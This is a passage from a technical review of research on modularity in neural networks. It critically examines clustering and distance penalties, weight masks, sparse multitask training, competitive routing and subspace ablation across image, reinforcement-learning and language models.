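But these results don't show that the extra term caused the specialization. Any division of a layer into four groups will probably leave some groups more useful for some classes than for others, so the clustered network has to be compared with an ordinary one. The July 2025 version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concluded instead that the clustered models specialized no more than ordinary ones. This version covers the CIFAR-10 classifier and three language models: GPT-2 and Pythia, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry data. It kept the February version's other main finding, that clustered models have smaller circuits.

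The GPT-2 results suggest that separating clusters may make them redundant rather than specialized. The team selected examples that the intact model predicted correctly and ran ON tests, leaving on one of the four clusters at a time. According to the paper's main text, most examples needed only one or two clusters in the clustered model, while many needed three or four in the ordinary model. An appendix instead describes the same figures as the number of clusters that failed when left on alone. On that reading, many examples in the clustered model had only one failing cluster, so any of the other three could handle them alone.

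The appendix's reading is probably right, because the appendix gives the actual counting procedure. Under that reading, about 30% of the examples in the ordinary model failed no matter which cluster was left on, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. The clusters had become more independent without dividing up the work.

This is less surprising because the loss rewards C, which depends only on where the weights are. Two clusters can therefore learn the same thing without lowering C. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the extra term also applies to only one layer, so every cluster can receive information from the whole photograph and send results to all ten outputs. The two-block network in the second section had the same weakness, since its output layer combined two perfectly separate blocks for every answer.

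### Penalties on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took a different approach, inspired by the cost of long nerve fibres in the brain. They gave every neuron a position in space and penalized each connection by its length times its strength:

L = L_task + λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two connected neurons. Biases have a similar penalty. With the settings for the simplest tasks, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.1 for a connection to the neuron straight ahead and 2.1 for one across the full width of the network.

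The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neurons that need to be connected may start far apart, and gradient descent cannot move them. Every 200 training steps, the procedure therefore tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, along with all their weights. A swap can shorten the connections without changing what the network computes.

One network had to compute two unrelated formulas, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel modules, one running from x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other from x₁ and x₃ to y₂. In this case, the wiring does constrain function, because if no path leads from x₁ to y₁, changing x₁ cannot change y₁. However, Liu, Gan and Tegmark judged the separation from drawings, in which very weak connections are too thin to see.

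Another network computed x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. It also formed two parallel modules, presumably one for each product. Each output depends on both products, so removing either module would damage both outputs. This looks like a trained version of the two-block network. Its modules would match natural steps in the computation, but neither would be specialized for a single output.

The modules are harder to interpret in a network that learned addition modulo 59, the clock-style arithmetic from the first section. Three modules formed, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The large drop suggests that each module supplies partial evidence and that the network needs to combine all three. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, but if each module could compute the answer alone, the remaining two would still produce the same answer after the third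 was removed.

The number of modules also varied with the random starting weights and was usually odd. Even a tiny change to those weights noticeably altered the later connections, although the modules stayed mostly in the same positions. Someone who has explained one of these networks may therefore have to start again with the next.

The penalty modestly reduced performance in most tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and the error on the two unrelated formulas rose by about a quarter. In a third formula task, which required the network to calculate a distance between points, the error rose about elevenfold but remained small.

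In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons on a square grid. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys, many of which share subtasks. The penalty combined an ordinary L1 term with one that penalized long connections between the hidden neurons. The team grouped neurons by function, based on how much each neuron's activity varied during each task, and then checked whether neurons in the same group were close together on the grid.

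In networks trained with a distance penalty, the important neurons were much closer together than in 10,000 copies with those neurons randomly rearranged. Networks with only the L1 term, or with no penalty, were within the range of their rearranged copies. The team found a similar pattern with 84 harder tasks. The comparison with ordinary networks is limited, though, because a neuron's position on the grid has no effect on training without a distance penalty. Similar neurons could be densely connected to one another without being neighbours, and measuring distances would not reveal it.

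The team also identified the functional groups from activity alone, without ablation. The experiment shows that a distance penalty can bring neurons with similar activity together, but not that each group performs its own subtask or that the other groups could work without it. The trained network had a second peak of fairly strong connections at longer distances, which the team attributed to links between modules.

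### An agent with separate modules for each direction

The strongest evidence that a distance penalty can produce functional modules comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to navigate simple grid worlds. In one task, the network had to reach a key. In two others, one of them three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles.

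Their penalty also combined distance with neuron relocation, but it grew with the logarithm of a weight's size instead of the size itself. This puts more pressure on small weights than on large ones, which tends to eliminate weak connections. After 80% of training, the team pruned the weakest connections and finished training without the penalty.

To find the modules, they used the Louvain algorithm, which groups neurons to raise Q. The standard version often split one visible module into several because Q's baseline includes expected connections between layers that cannot be connected. They therefore extended the algorithm to account for correlations in activity. This makes the modules more useful, but any match between them and activity clusters is partly a result of the method.

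They then tested the modules by intervening on the weights. To disable a module, they set all its parameters to −50. These are the results for two networks trained on the key task, with the share of actions in each direction over 10,000 episodes:

| Network | Condition | Up/down | Left/right | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | Intact | 51% | 49% | 0.94 |
| | Module 0 disabled | 2% | 98% | 0.35 |
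| | Module 1 disabled | 97% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Weak penalty | Intact | 50% | 50% | 0.99 |
| | Module 0 disabled | 5% | 95% | 0.40 |
| | Module 1 disabled | 72% | 28% | 0.16 |

The strong penalty produced a clear double dissociation. The weak penalty kept performance almost perfect but separated the two directions less completely. In the three-dimensional task, a network formed three modules, and disabling each one reduced movement along a different axis to about 6% of actions.

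However, the dissociation partly results from the method. If a module includes the outputs for "up" and "down", making all its weights strongly negative should suppress those actions whatever the module had learned. Reversing the signs of the weights is a better test of whether the module guides the choice between them. In the strongly penalized network, reversing the signs of module 0's weights changed the ratio of successful to failed up/down actions from 37:1 to 1:103, so these weights affect whether the agent moves the correct way along that axis.

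It is less clear how well the rest of the network works without a module. In the obstacle tasks, the share of actions that led to failure did not rise when Soligo and colleagues disabled a module, which they take as a sign that the remaining modules kept their decision-making ability. But the agent also took more actions per episode, and for one module in the three-dimensional task, the published figures imply that the share of episodes ending in failure rose from about 23% to 60%. Some decline is inevitable, because an agent that can hardly move forward cannot reach most goals. A fairer test would place each goal where the agent could reach it using only the remaining directions.

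The separation also reduced performance. When clear modules emerged, average return had fallen by about 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks, but by less than 1% in the key task.

### Why the penalties gave different results

The tasks are probably a large part of the answer. Moving left or right and moving up or down are separate decisions, and the two unrelated formulas share no inputs. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that specialization needs separable inputs. Photographs of cats and dogs, in contrast, share many features, and so do the contexts in which different words appear. A network that had to recognize each in its own cluster would need to learn many features twice.

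The two kinds of penalty also encourage different structures. C needs a fixed number of clusters and rewards their separation in a given matrix, even if the neighbouring layers mix the clusters together. A distance penalty covers connections throughout the network, so separate paths can form from input to output. It also penalizes connections inside a module, which discourages the network from learning the same thing in two modules. The number of modules can adapt to the task. Soligo and colleagues usually found two modules for movement in two dimensions and three for movement in three dimensions. They found one in the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis.

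Their experiments provide some direct evidence that distance matters. When they removed the distance weighting but kept a sparsity penalty, the modules in the weights matched the clusters in activity less closely. Relocating neurons made the modules more isolated but did not improve the match.

But even among networks trained with a distance penalty, better structural separation did not always make the modules match activity clusters. When the team removed the penalty on connections to the neuron straight ahead, the modules became highly isolated, yet their agreement with activity clusters never exceeded 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

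The networks also differ greatly in size. A policy network with 64 hidden neurons may have only a few useful ways to organize its computation, while GPT-2 has thousands of neurons in each of several layers and far more to learn. These studies don't show how much of the contrast comes from size, the task or the penalty. Training the grid-world agents with Golechha and colleagues' loss, or their image classifier with a distance penalty, would help separate these explanations.

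### Are smaller circuits easier to understand?

Golechha and colleagues see a benefit in smaller circuits, even without more specialization. They used automated pruning to remove every connection that a network did not need to recognize a given class, then counted the remaining parameters. In the CIFAR-10 classifier trained without the extra term, these circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters than in the clustered one. The difference ranged from 33% for aeroplanes to 90% for either dogs or a neighbouring class in the chart.

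 The range is more certain than which class belongs at either end of it.

Removing the links between clusters could explain the entire gain, though Golechha and colleagues do not attribute the gain to this. They count 1,024 removed links, or about 0.4% of the network's weights, which seems too few to matter. But the clustered layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, and if its four clusters are equal in size, 1,024 is the number inside clusters. The other 3,072 run between clusters and make up about 1.1% of the network's 267,312 weights. Each circuit is less than 1% of the network, so there are more links between clusters than weights in any circuit. Counting how many weights in the ordinary network's circuits run between clusters would show whether removing them explains the gain.

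They also argue mathematically that separation simplifies a network. A ReLU network follows a single linear rule as long as the same neurons stay active, so the number of possible activity patterns limits the number of rules. A layer of 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns. For four separate clusters of 16, they add the clusters' patterns together and get only 4 × 2¹⁶, or 262,144.

That total is correct for studying the clusters one at a time. But the layer can combine any pattern in one cluster with any pattern in the others, which gives (2¹⁶)⁴ = 2⁶⁴ patterns again. For example, three unconnected neurons that compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃) have 2³ = 8 joint patterns, not 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

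A similar argument, that separate clusters have room for far fewer features in superposition, is correct if each feature stays inside one cluster. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so several small clusters have far fewer of them in total than one large network. But features can also lie along directions that cross clusters, as the sum and the difference did in the two-block network, whose blocks had no links between them.

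Whether a smaller circuit is easier to understand depends on what made the larger one difficult. Sometimes the larger one just has too many connections. Soligo and colleagues found that a network could win every game of Pong with 37 parameters instead of 435. They could see in their sparse networks that the agent relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so this shortcut worked in training but would fail against an opponent that played differently. The team removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent with little loss of performance. The Pong network had only one module, so this insight came from sparsity rather than from separating modules.

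In other cases, the method is hard to recognize. Golechha and colleagues used their extra term to train a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do clock-style addition. It learned the same Fourier-based method as an ordinary network. Separate clusters may reduce the number of connections to search, but an interpreter would still need to recognize the mathematics.

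Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a classifier to separate points in two interlocking crescents, and made it so sparse that they could write it as a formula with thirteen different constants. The formula gives the network's answer for any point, but the shape of the boundary between the crescents is not obvious from its constants. To see what each weight contributed, they set the weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary.

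## Starting from the function: weight masks and sparse multitask training

Most of the experiments described so far start with clusters and test what they do. An investigator can instead choose a task, find the weights that serve it, and check whether those weights form a separate part of the network. This tests for functional modules directly, but only for tasks the investigator thinks to choose.

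### Training a mask over frozen weights

Csordás and colleagues first train a network on a whole task and then freeze its weights. They give every weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. A complete set of switches is a mask. Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off switch gradually, so each switch depends on an adjustable number lᵢ:

P(keep weight i) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ))

All the switches start with a probability of 0.9. At each step, the procedure draws on/off settings at random from these probabilities, runs the masked network on examples of one subtask, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

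L = L_task + α Σ lᵢ

The second term lowers every lᵢ, while the error term raises it for weights the subtask needs. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. The switches have to be all-or-nothing because a mask that could take any value could rescale the weights, and so change what the network computes.

If the constant α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the subtask doesn't need, and two subtasks may seem to share more than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes essential weights. The team set α by training masks on the whole task, raising it until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly. The masks were fairly stable, since when the team trained two masks for the same pair of image classes, the weights in both masks made up about 93% of the weights in either.

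### Different operations overlap, identical ones do not

The team looked for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and module reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A network could learn addition once and use the same weights for both pairs.

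The team then removed the weights in each mask and measured what the remaining network could do. Chance performance is about 1%. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: same task | Feedforward: other task | LSTM: same task | LSTM: other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication | 17% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| First sum (a + b) | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
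| Second sum (c + d) | 21% | 92% | 2% | 99% |

There is a clear double dissociation between the two sums, even though both parts do the same thing, but not between addition and multiplication. In the feedforward network, multiplication still partly works without the addition weights, but addition fails without the multiplication weights. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing its weights does more damage in general.

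Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that routing data from different places into one module is hard for networks to learn because the same weights must both move and transform the data. To check that their method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, making the two sums indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

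A double dissociation between weights therefore doesn't show that a network is organized by type of operation. The weights for the first sum may not be the only ones that can compute it. In one variant, the team removed the first sum's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact. The network still got about 90% of both sums right, apparently because it contained spare subnetworks outside the mask.

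Masks and clustering also led to different results on image classifiers. The team trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, which removed the weights that only the missing class needed. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on that class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network mistook them for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found little class-specific damage when they disabled clusters of neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks. The networks and tests differ, but the weights that serve one class could easily be spread over many clusters.

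### A mask can make a subnetwork instead of finding one

Choosing which weights to keep can change a network greatly. Even 20 weights allow 2²⁰ possible masks, or about a million different networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10 they reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4%. The masked networks had learned nothing before masking, so the search for a mask created their ability rather than revealing an ability they already had.

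Csordás and colleagues knew of this result and looked for signs of it in their own networks. They masked only the early layers or only the later ones. If masking had built a new computation, the masked layers should have sent signals that the unmasked layers could not use. But accuracy usually dropped only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two sums. It may have relied on several redundant pathways that the mask cut in half.

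A more direct control is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* with an image network, ResNet50, and a small language model, BERT-Small. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke the rule. The team trained one mask for "inside" and another for "touching".

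They tested each mask by keeping only the weights it selected and by removing those weights. A network with only the "inside" weights should do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition, and a network without those weights should show the reverse. Trained networks generally followed this pattern, though not for every subtask.

Untrained networks often passed the first test too, but they failed the second. Removing the weights reduced the untrained ResNet50 to chance on everything, and it often left the untrained BERT-Small better at the subtask whose weights were gone. The first test is weak because it measures almost exactly what the mask was trained to do, whereas nothing in that training rewards the leftover weights for doing the other subtask. Trained networks differed significantly from untrained ones in all but three sets of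 results, and Lepori and colleagues could not count those three as evidence of modules.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Researchers can measure each weight's effect separately instead of training a mask. Shi, Ouyang and Qian take this approach in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (October 2026) and examine whether pressure to use few weights makes a network specialize.

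Their main network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 127. It calculates a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), and keeps the last seven binary digits of each result, which is the remainder after dividing by 128. For a = 12 and b = 5, this gives 17, 60, 16, 25 and 76. The network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. All five calculations share these layers, but each has its own seven outputs.

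Training minimizes the average error on the five rules plus a penalty:

L = L_task + l Σ (mean of |w|^γ in each weight matrix)

The strength l controls how much the penalty matters. With γ = 1 it is an L1 penalty, and with γ = 2 it is L2. (In the comparisons of strength below, l is five times the coefficient that the team used in training, so a strength of 5 means a coefficient of 1.)

After training, the team silences one weight at a time and records how much each rule's outputs change. The score of weight q for rule r is the average squared change:

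S(r, q) = average of ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x with q silenced)‖²

For each rule, they select the top quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with practically no effect. They then silence all the other weights at once and test the network on all five rules. The network kept much of its accuracy on the rule the weights were selected for, and its accuracy on the other rules fell. The same procedure gave similar results with logical rules, with pairs of handwritten digits as inputs, and in a tiny transformer.

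The drop in accuracy on other rules can look small even when a part has completely lost the ability to compute them, because accuracy is measured over individual binary digits and guessing gets half of them right. If the full network gets 80% right, a part that performs at chance has a relative accuracy of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Some digits also need no calculation, such as the second-lowest binary digit of a square, which is always 0. The team also scored and tested the weights on the same examples, though these were not the training examples.

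### The specialization score M

To measure how exclusively the weights serve particular rules, Shi, Ouyang and Qian first adjust the scores for the size of each rule's outputs. For each weight, pᵣ is the share of its total score that belongs to rule r, counting only the rules for which it was selected. With five rules, the weight's specialization is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5)

M is the average of z over the weights in a matrix, with more important weights counting more. The value of z is 1 for a weight that serves one rule, 0.375 for a weight that serves two rules equally, and 0 for a weight that serves all five equally.

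The team tracked M during training in the three weight matrices that lead into the hidden layers, estimating the scores from derivatives because this took less computation. Without a penalty, the final median M was 0.278 in the first matrix, 0.375 in the second and 0.277 in the third. With a penalty of strength 5, the median in the third matrix rose from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000, which is about the score of a weight with 95% of its importance on one rule and 5% on another. Doubling the strength to 10 gave a final median of 0.874, so the effect had levelled off.

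However, M's chance level depends on the share of weights selected for each rule. Suppose we picked a quarter of the weights at random for each rule and treated them all as equally important. M would be about 0.51. The networks without a penalty scored below this, which suggests that their rules shared important weights more than random selections would. If we picked only 2% for each rule, M would be about 0.95, because small random selections rarely overlap. A penalty strength of 5 greatly reduced the share of weights selected, so some of the rise in M could come from sparsity alone. The score of 0.883 still means that the important weights in the third matrix mostly serve one rule each. To find out whether training separated the rules more than sparsity would, the team could shuffle each rule's scores among the surviving weights and recalculate M. They report no such baseline, and no comparison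 with random masks or untrained networks. The missing comparison with untrained networks matters less here than in mask training, because this method doesn't search for a working subnetwork.

The form of the penalty mattered too. At a strength of 5, L1 and a penalty with γ = 0.5 left small sets of weights that preserved their rules well, with high M in the deeper matrices. L2 left larger sets that preserved the rules less well and specialized less. An L2 penalty, like Golechha and colleagues' reward for separate clusters, does little to remove weak connections, whereas an L1 penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones.

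The first matrix remained comparatively shared at every penalty strength. Early features may be useful for several rules, but the matrix's distance from the outputs probably also contributes. A weight in the first matrix can affect all five answers through the later layers, while a weight in the third leads to a neuron that connects onward only to the outputs. If the penalty leaves that neuron connected only to the block for a², every weight leading into it serves only a². This would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that sharing depends on the inputs and outputs. Training the same network with one shared output block and an input that identifies the rule would show how much of the specialization depends on separate outputs.

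### Parts without communities

The parts that Shi, Ouyang and Qian identify are sets of weights with a common effect, which may or may not be densely linked to one another. Two weights that both matter for a + b could lie in different layers and have no neuron in common. They do not cluster the network's graph or report Q or n-cut.

The sparse networks need not have clearer clusters. In Filan and colleagues' fully connected image classifiers, L1 penalties made the weights less clustered relative to shuffled copies. The tasks were different, so this doesn't contradict the new result, but the same kind of penalty could improve functional separation without making the clusters clearer. One could check this by clustering the neurons of the trained arithmetic networks by connection strength and seeing whether weights that serve the same rule tend to fall in the same cluster.

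The team also tested whether the parts could work in new combinations. The fifth rule, a(a + b), can be built from the others in two ways. In the first, the addition part computes a + b, and the multiplication part multiplies the result by a. In the second, the squaring and multiplication parts compute a² and ab, and the addition part adds them. With a = 12 and b = 5, the first route gives 12 × 17 = 204, which wraps round to 76. In the second, a² = 144 wraps round to 16, and adding ab = 60 also gives 76.

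Both routes worked without retraining. At strengths of 5 and 10, they matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the fifth rule. This shows that the parts still compute their functions on inputs that come from other parts. It is weaker evidence that the parts are separate, because the full network could probably do the same. An experimenter could run the full network once, read the sum from its addition outputs, feed that back in with *a*, and read the multiplication outputs. Comparing these results with those from the extracted parts would show whether extraction made any difference. The paper also tests parts by keeping them and silencing the rest. It does not remove a whole part and check that the network can still compute the other rules, the test that exposed the untrained networks in Lepori and colleagues' study.

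### Competition between groups of neurons

Both methods above look for parts after training. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026), Rossigneux and Haroun instead make the parts compete during training. They argue that modularity "should emerge from learned routing, not from weight structure", where routing means deciding which group of neurons handles each input.

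They divide a layer of 512 neurons into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest total activity stays on, and the network sets the others to zero. No label tells the network which group to use. Training adds a routing term to the usual error:

L = L_task + α [average H(q(x)) − H(q̄)]

The four numbers in q(x) are the groups' shares for image x, calculated from their activity, and q̄ is their average over a batch of images. H is entropy, which is low when one group dominates and high when all four are equal. The first term therefore rewards having one group dominate for each image. The second rewards using all four groups equally across the batch. Without it, the same group could dominate for every image. In the main version, the groups have soft edges and also compete for neurons.

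Using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the team compared this method with ordinary training and with Golechha and colleagues' reward for separate clusters. They used mutual information to measure how much one can learn about an image's class from the winning group. With four groups, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information between class and winning group |
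|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Reward for separate clusters | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.84% | 0.649 |

Competition made the groups far more informative but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Two classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a main group about three times as often as expected by chance. The method worked better in the second and third fully connected layers than in the first, where choosing a single group reduced accuracy. This resembles the shared early layers in the arithmetic network.

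Associating a group with certain classes is not enough to make it independent. The groups also had to be trained with the others turned off. In a control experiment, the team kept the routing term but left all four groups on during training. The groups still became associated with different classes, but the network performed poorly when only the winning group stayed on during testing, because each group had come to depend on the others.

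The team then tested the effect of each group by ablation. They assigned every class to the group that won most often on its images, removed one group at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that group's classes with the loss on all others:

| Training | Layer | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
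| Separate clusters | second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Competition | second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Separate clusters | third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Competition | third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In the second layer, competition raised the mutual information about eighteenfold but hardly changed the difference in percentage points. With competition, the winning group is much more informative about the class, but removing it is not much more selective than removing an arbitrary block of neurons from an ordinary network. In the third layer, competition did make the damage more selective.

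The networks with separate clusters had the largest difference in the second layer, even though their groups carried almost no information about the class. But these networks divided the classes very unevenly. One group was the main one for 69 of the 100 classes in the second layer, and another was the main one for 86 in the third. With competition, each group was the main one for 23 to 28 classes. The table comes from a single training run of each kind, so the exact differences could change with another random start.

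## Functions that separate by direction and not by neuron

The methods described so far sort whole neurons or whole weights into parts. They cannot separate two functions that share every neuron, even if the network keeps those functions perfectly distinct. Suppose a network needs two quantities, f and g, and stores them in two neurons as

h₁ = (f + g)/√2, h₂ = (f − g)/√2

The next layer can recover both exactly, since f = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. An experimenter could silence one neuron, or could instead remove one direction from the neurons' joint activity. The activity extends along the direction (1, 1)/√2 by (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is f. Subtracting that much activity in that direction leaves h₁ = g/√2 and h₂ = −g/√2. With f = 3 and g = 1, the next layer would recover these values:

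| Intervention | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Silence h₁ | 1 | −1 |
| Silence h₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the direction (1, −1)/√2 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron spoils both quantities, f and g, whereas removing either quantity's direction spoils only that quantity (a perfect double dissociation). Putting the two neurons in the same group or in different groups does not separate f from g, whether the groups come from weights, activity or ablations. Superposition is not the cause, because there are as many neurons as quantities.

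### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for this kind of separation in trained networks. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and divide the resulting coordinates, z = Qh, into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. They distinguish three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

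- At the unit level, Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the activity. Each block is then a subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activity, at right angles to the other blocks.
- At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the largest factor by which Q stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

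A rotation is enough to separate the functions in the two-neuron example. But suppose the network stores f along (1, 0) and g along (0.6, 0.8), so that h₁ = f + 0.6g and h₂ = 0.8g. No rotation separates f and g completely, because these directions are not at right angles. A more general linear map does, because h₁ − 0.75h₂ = f and 1.25h₂ = g. Its condition number is 2, but would be about 11 if the two directions were only 10 degrees apart. The limit on the condition number therefore stops the map from separating two functions by magnifying a tiny difference between them.

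### Recurrent networks: a test by ablation

For recurrent networks, the team trains Q together with two simple readouts. One has to produce the right answers for task A from the first block alone, and the other has to do the same for task B from the second block. The team then runs the network on 500 new trials per task, sets one block to zero at every time step, and converts the remaining coordinates back into neural activity. A double dissociation index (DDI) summarizes the results:

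DDI = smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss (or 0 if this is negative)

The intended loss is the drop in accuracy on the task whose block the team removed, and the collateral loss is the drop on the other task. One experiment used ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal for which of the two to judge. The average accuracies were:

| Condition | Motion | Colour |
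|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

At the linear level, the intended losses average 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the collateral losses average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger collateral loss from the smaller intended loss gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing would get half the answers right, which limits the index to about 0.37. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every subspace size the team tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

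However, removing the residual lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so each task also relies on activity outside its own subspace.

The other experiment used networks of 256 neurons that learned 11 cognitive tasks. The main comparison is between two tasks with little in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. One version of the network used softplus, a smoothed form of ReLU, and the other used tanh. In the softplus version, the activity of 74% of neurons varied more than three times as much during one of these tasks as during the other. In the tanh version, this was true of only 30%.

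| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned reordering of the neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Removing subspaces shows that the two tasks are partly separable in this network, but an investigator who looked only at neurons would conclude that it handles both with the same machinery.

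These scores are stronger than they look on a scale from 0 to 1, because an ablation that left one task at chance and the other unharmed would score only about 0.75 to 0.80. The team counted a response as correct if it fell in the fifth of the circle around the target, so random responses would be right 20% of the time, and the intact networks were more than 95% accurate.

The softplus column also shows that the search for a good map is imperfect. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, yet the linear score is lower. Because the search can miss good solutions, a low score for neurons doesn't rule out a good grouping.

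The dissociation did not extend to tasks that share a computation. The team also compared the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with a second set of stimuli to ignore. The index was at most 0.052 for softplus and 0.002 for tanh, even with the most favourable linear settings. So the evidence for hidden modules in the tanh network comes from only one of the three pairs of tasks tested.

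### Vision and language models: a test by retrieval

Pretrained models don't have two labelled tasks, so Saha and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains Q to give similar coordinates to related inputs and different coordinates to unrelated ones. For vision, they rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. Two renderings of the same scene should have similar content coordinates, and two scenes in the same style should have similar style coordinates. For language, they paired sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammar but different words.

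The researchers used retrieval to test the subspaces on new scenes, styles and sentences. For each test image, they found the 99 nearest images in the style subspace and counted how many shared its style. They repeated this in the content subspace and divided the style subspace's share of matches by the content subspace's share. A ratio of 1 means that the style subspace is no better than the content subspace at finding images in the same style. The content ratio divides the content subspace's share of same-content images by the style subspace's share. For language, the score is the fraction by which the wrong subspace falls short of the right one, so 0 means no separation and 1 means that the wrong subspace never succeeds.

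| Model and measure | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Pythia 410M, syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M, meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Swin-Base is an image classifier, and the other two are language models. The language models' scores are for the single nearest sentence. (The paper's main text attributes the Pythia figures to GPT-2 XL, but its appendix lists the two models separately.) Most of the other image models showed a similar pattern. The exception was the ResNet family, where even a linear map left both ratios below about 1.3.

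These results support a weaker claim than the ablations do. They show that a linear map can sort the information in a layer into largely separate blocks much better than a selection of neurons can, but not that the models use the blocks separately. The paper's abstract describes content and style, and syntax and semantics, as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the reported tests on these models use retrieval. The discussion proposes removing the content subspace as a natural next step, to see whether object recognition suffers while texture judgements survive.

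The motion and colour networks show why this step matters. The team also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each explained about 77% of the variation in the quantity it predicted, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network therefore didn't depend on either direction to use the information that direction carried.

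### Could the learned map create the separation?

A 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 adjustable entries, so perhaps training could find a double dissociation in almost any network. The selection procedure adds to this concern, because every 100 epochs the team estimated how selectively the current map would damage the two tasks, and at the end they kept the map with the best estimate. They ran the final test on new trials, which reduces the risk that the map did well only on the trials used to select it, but the scores are still for the best separation the search found.

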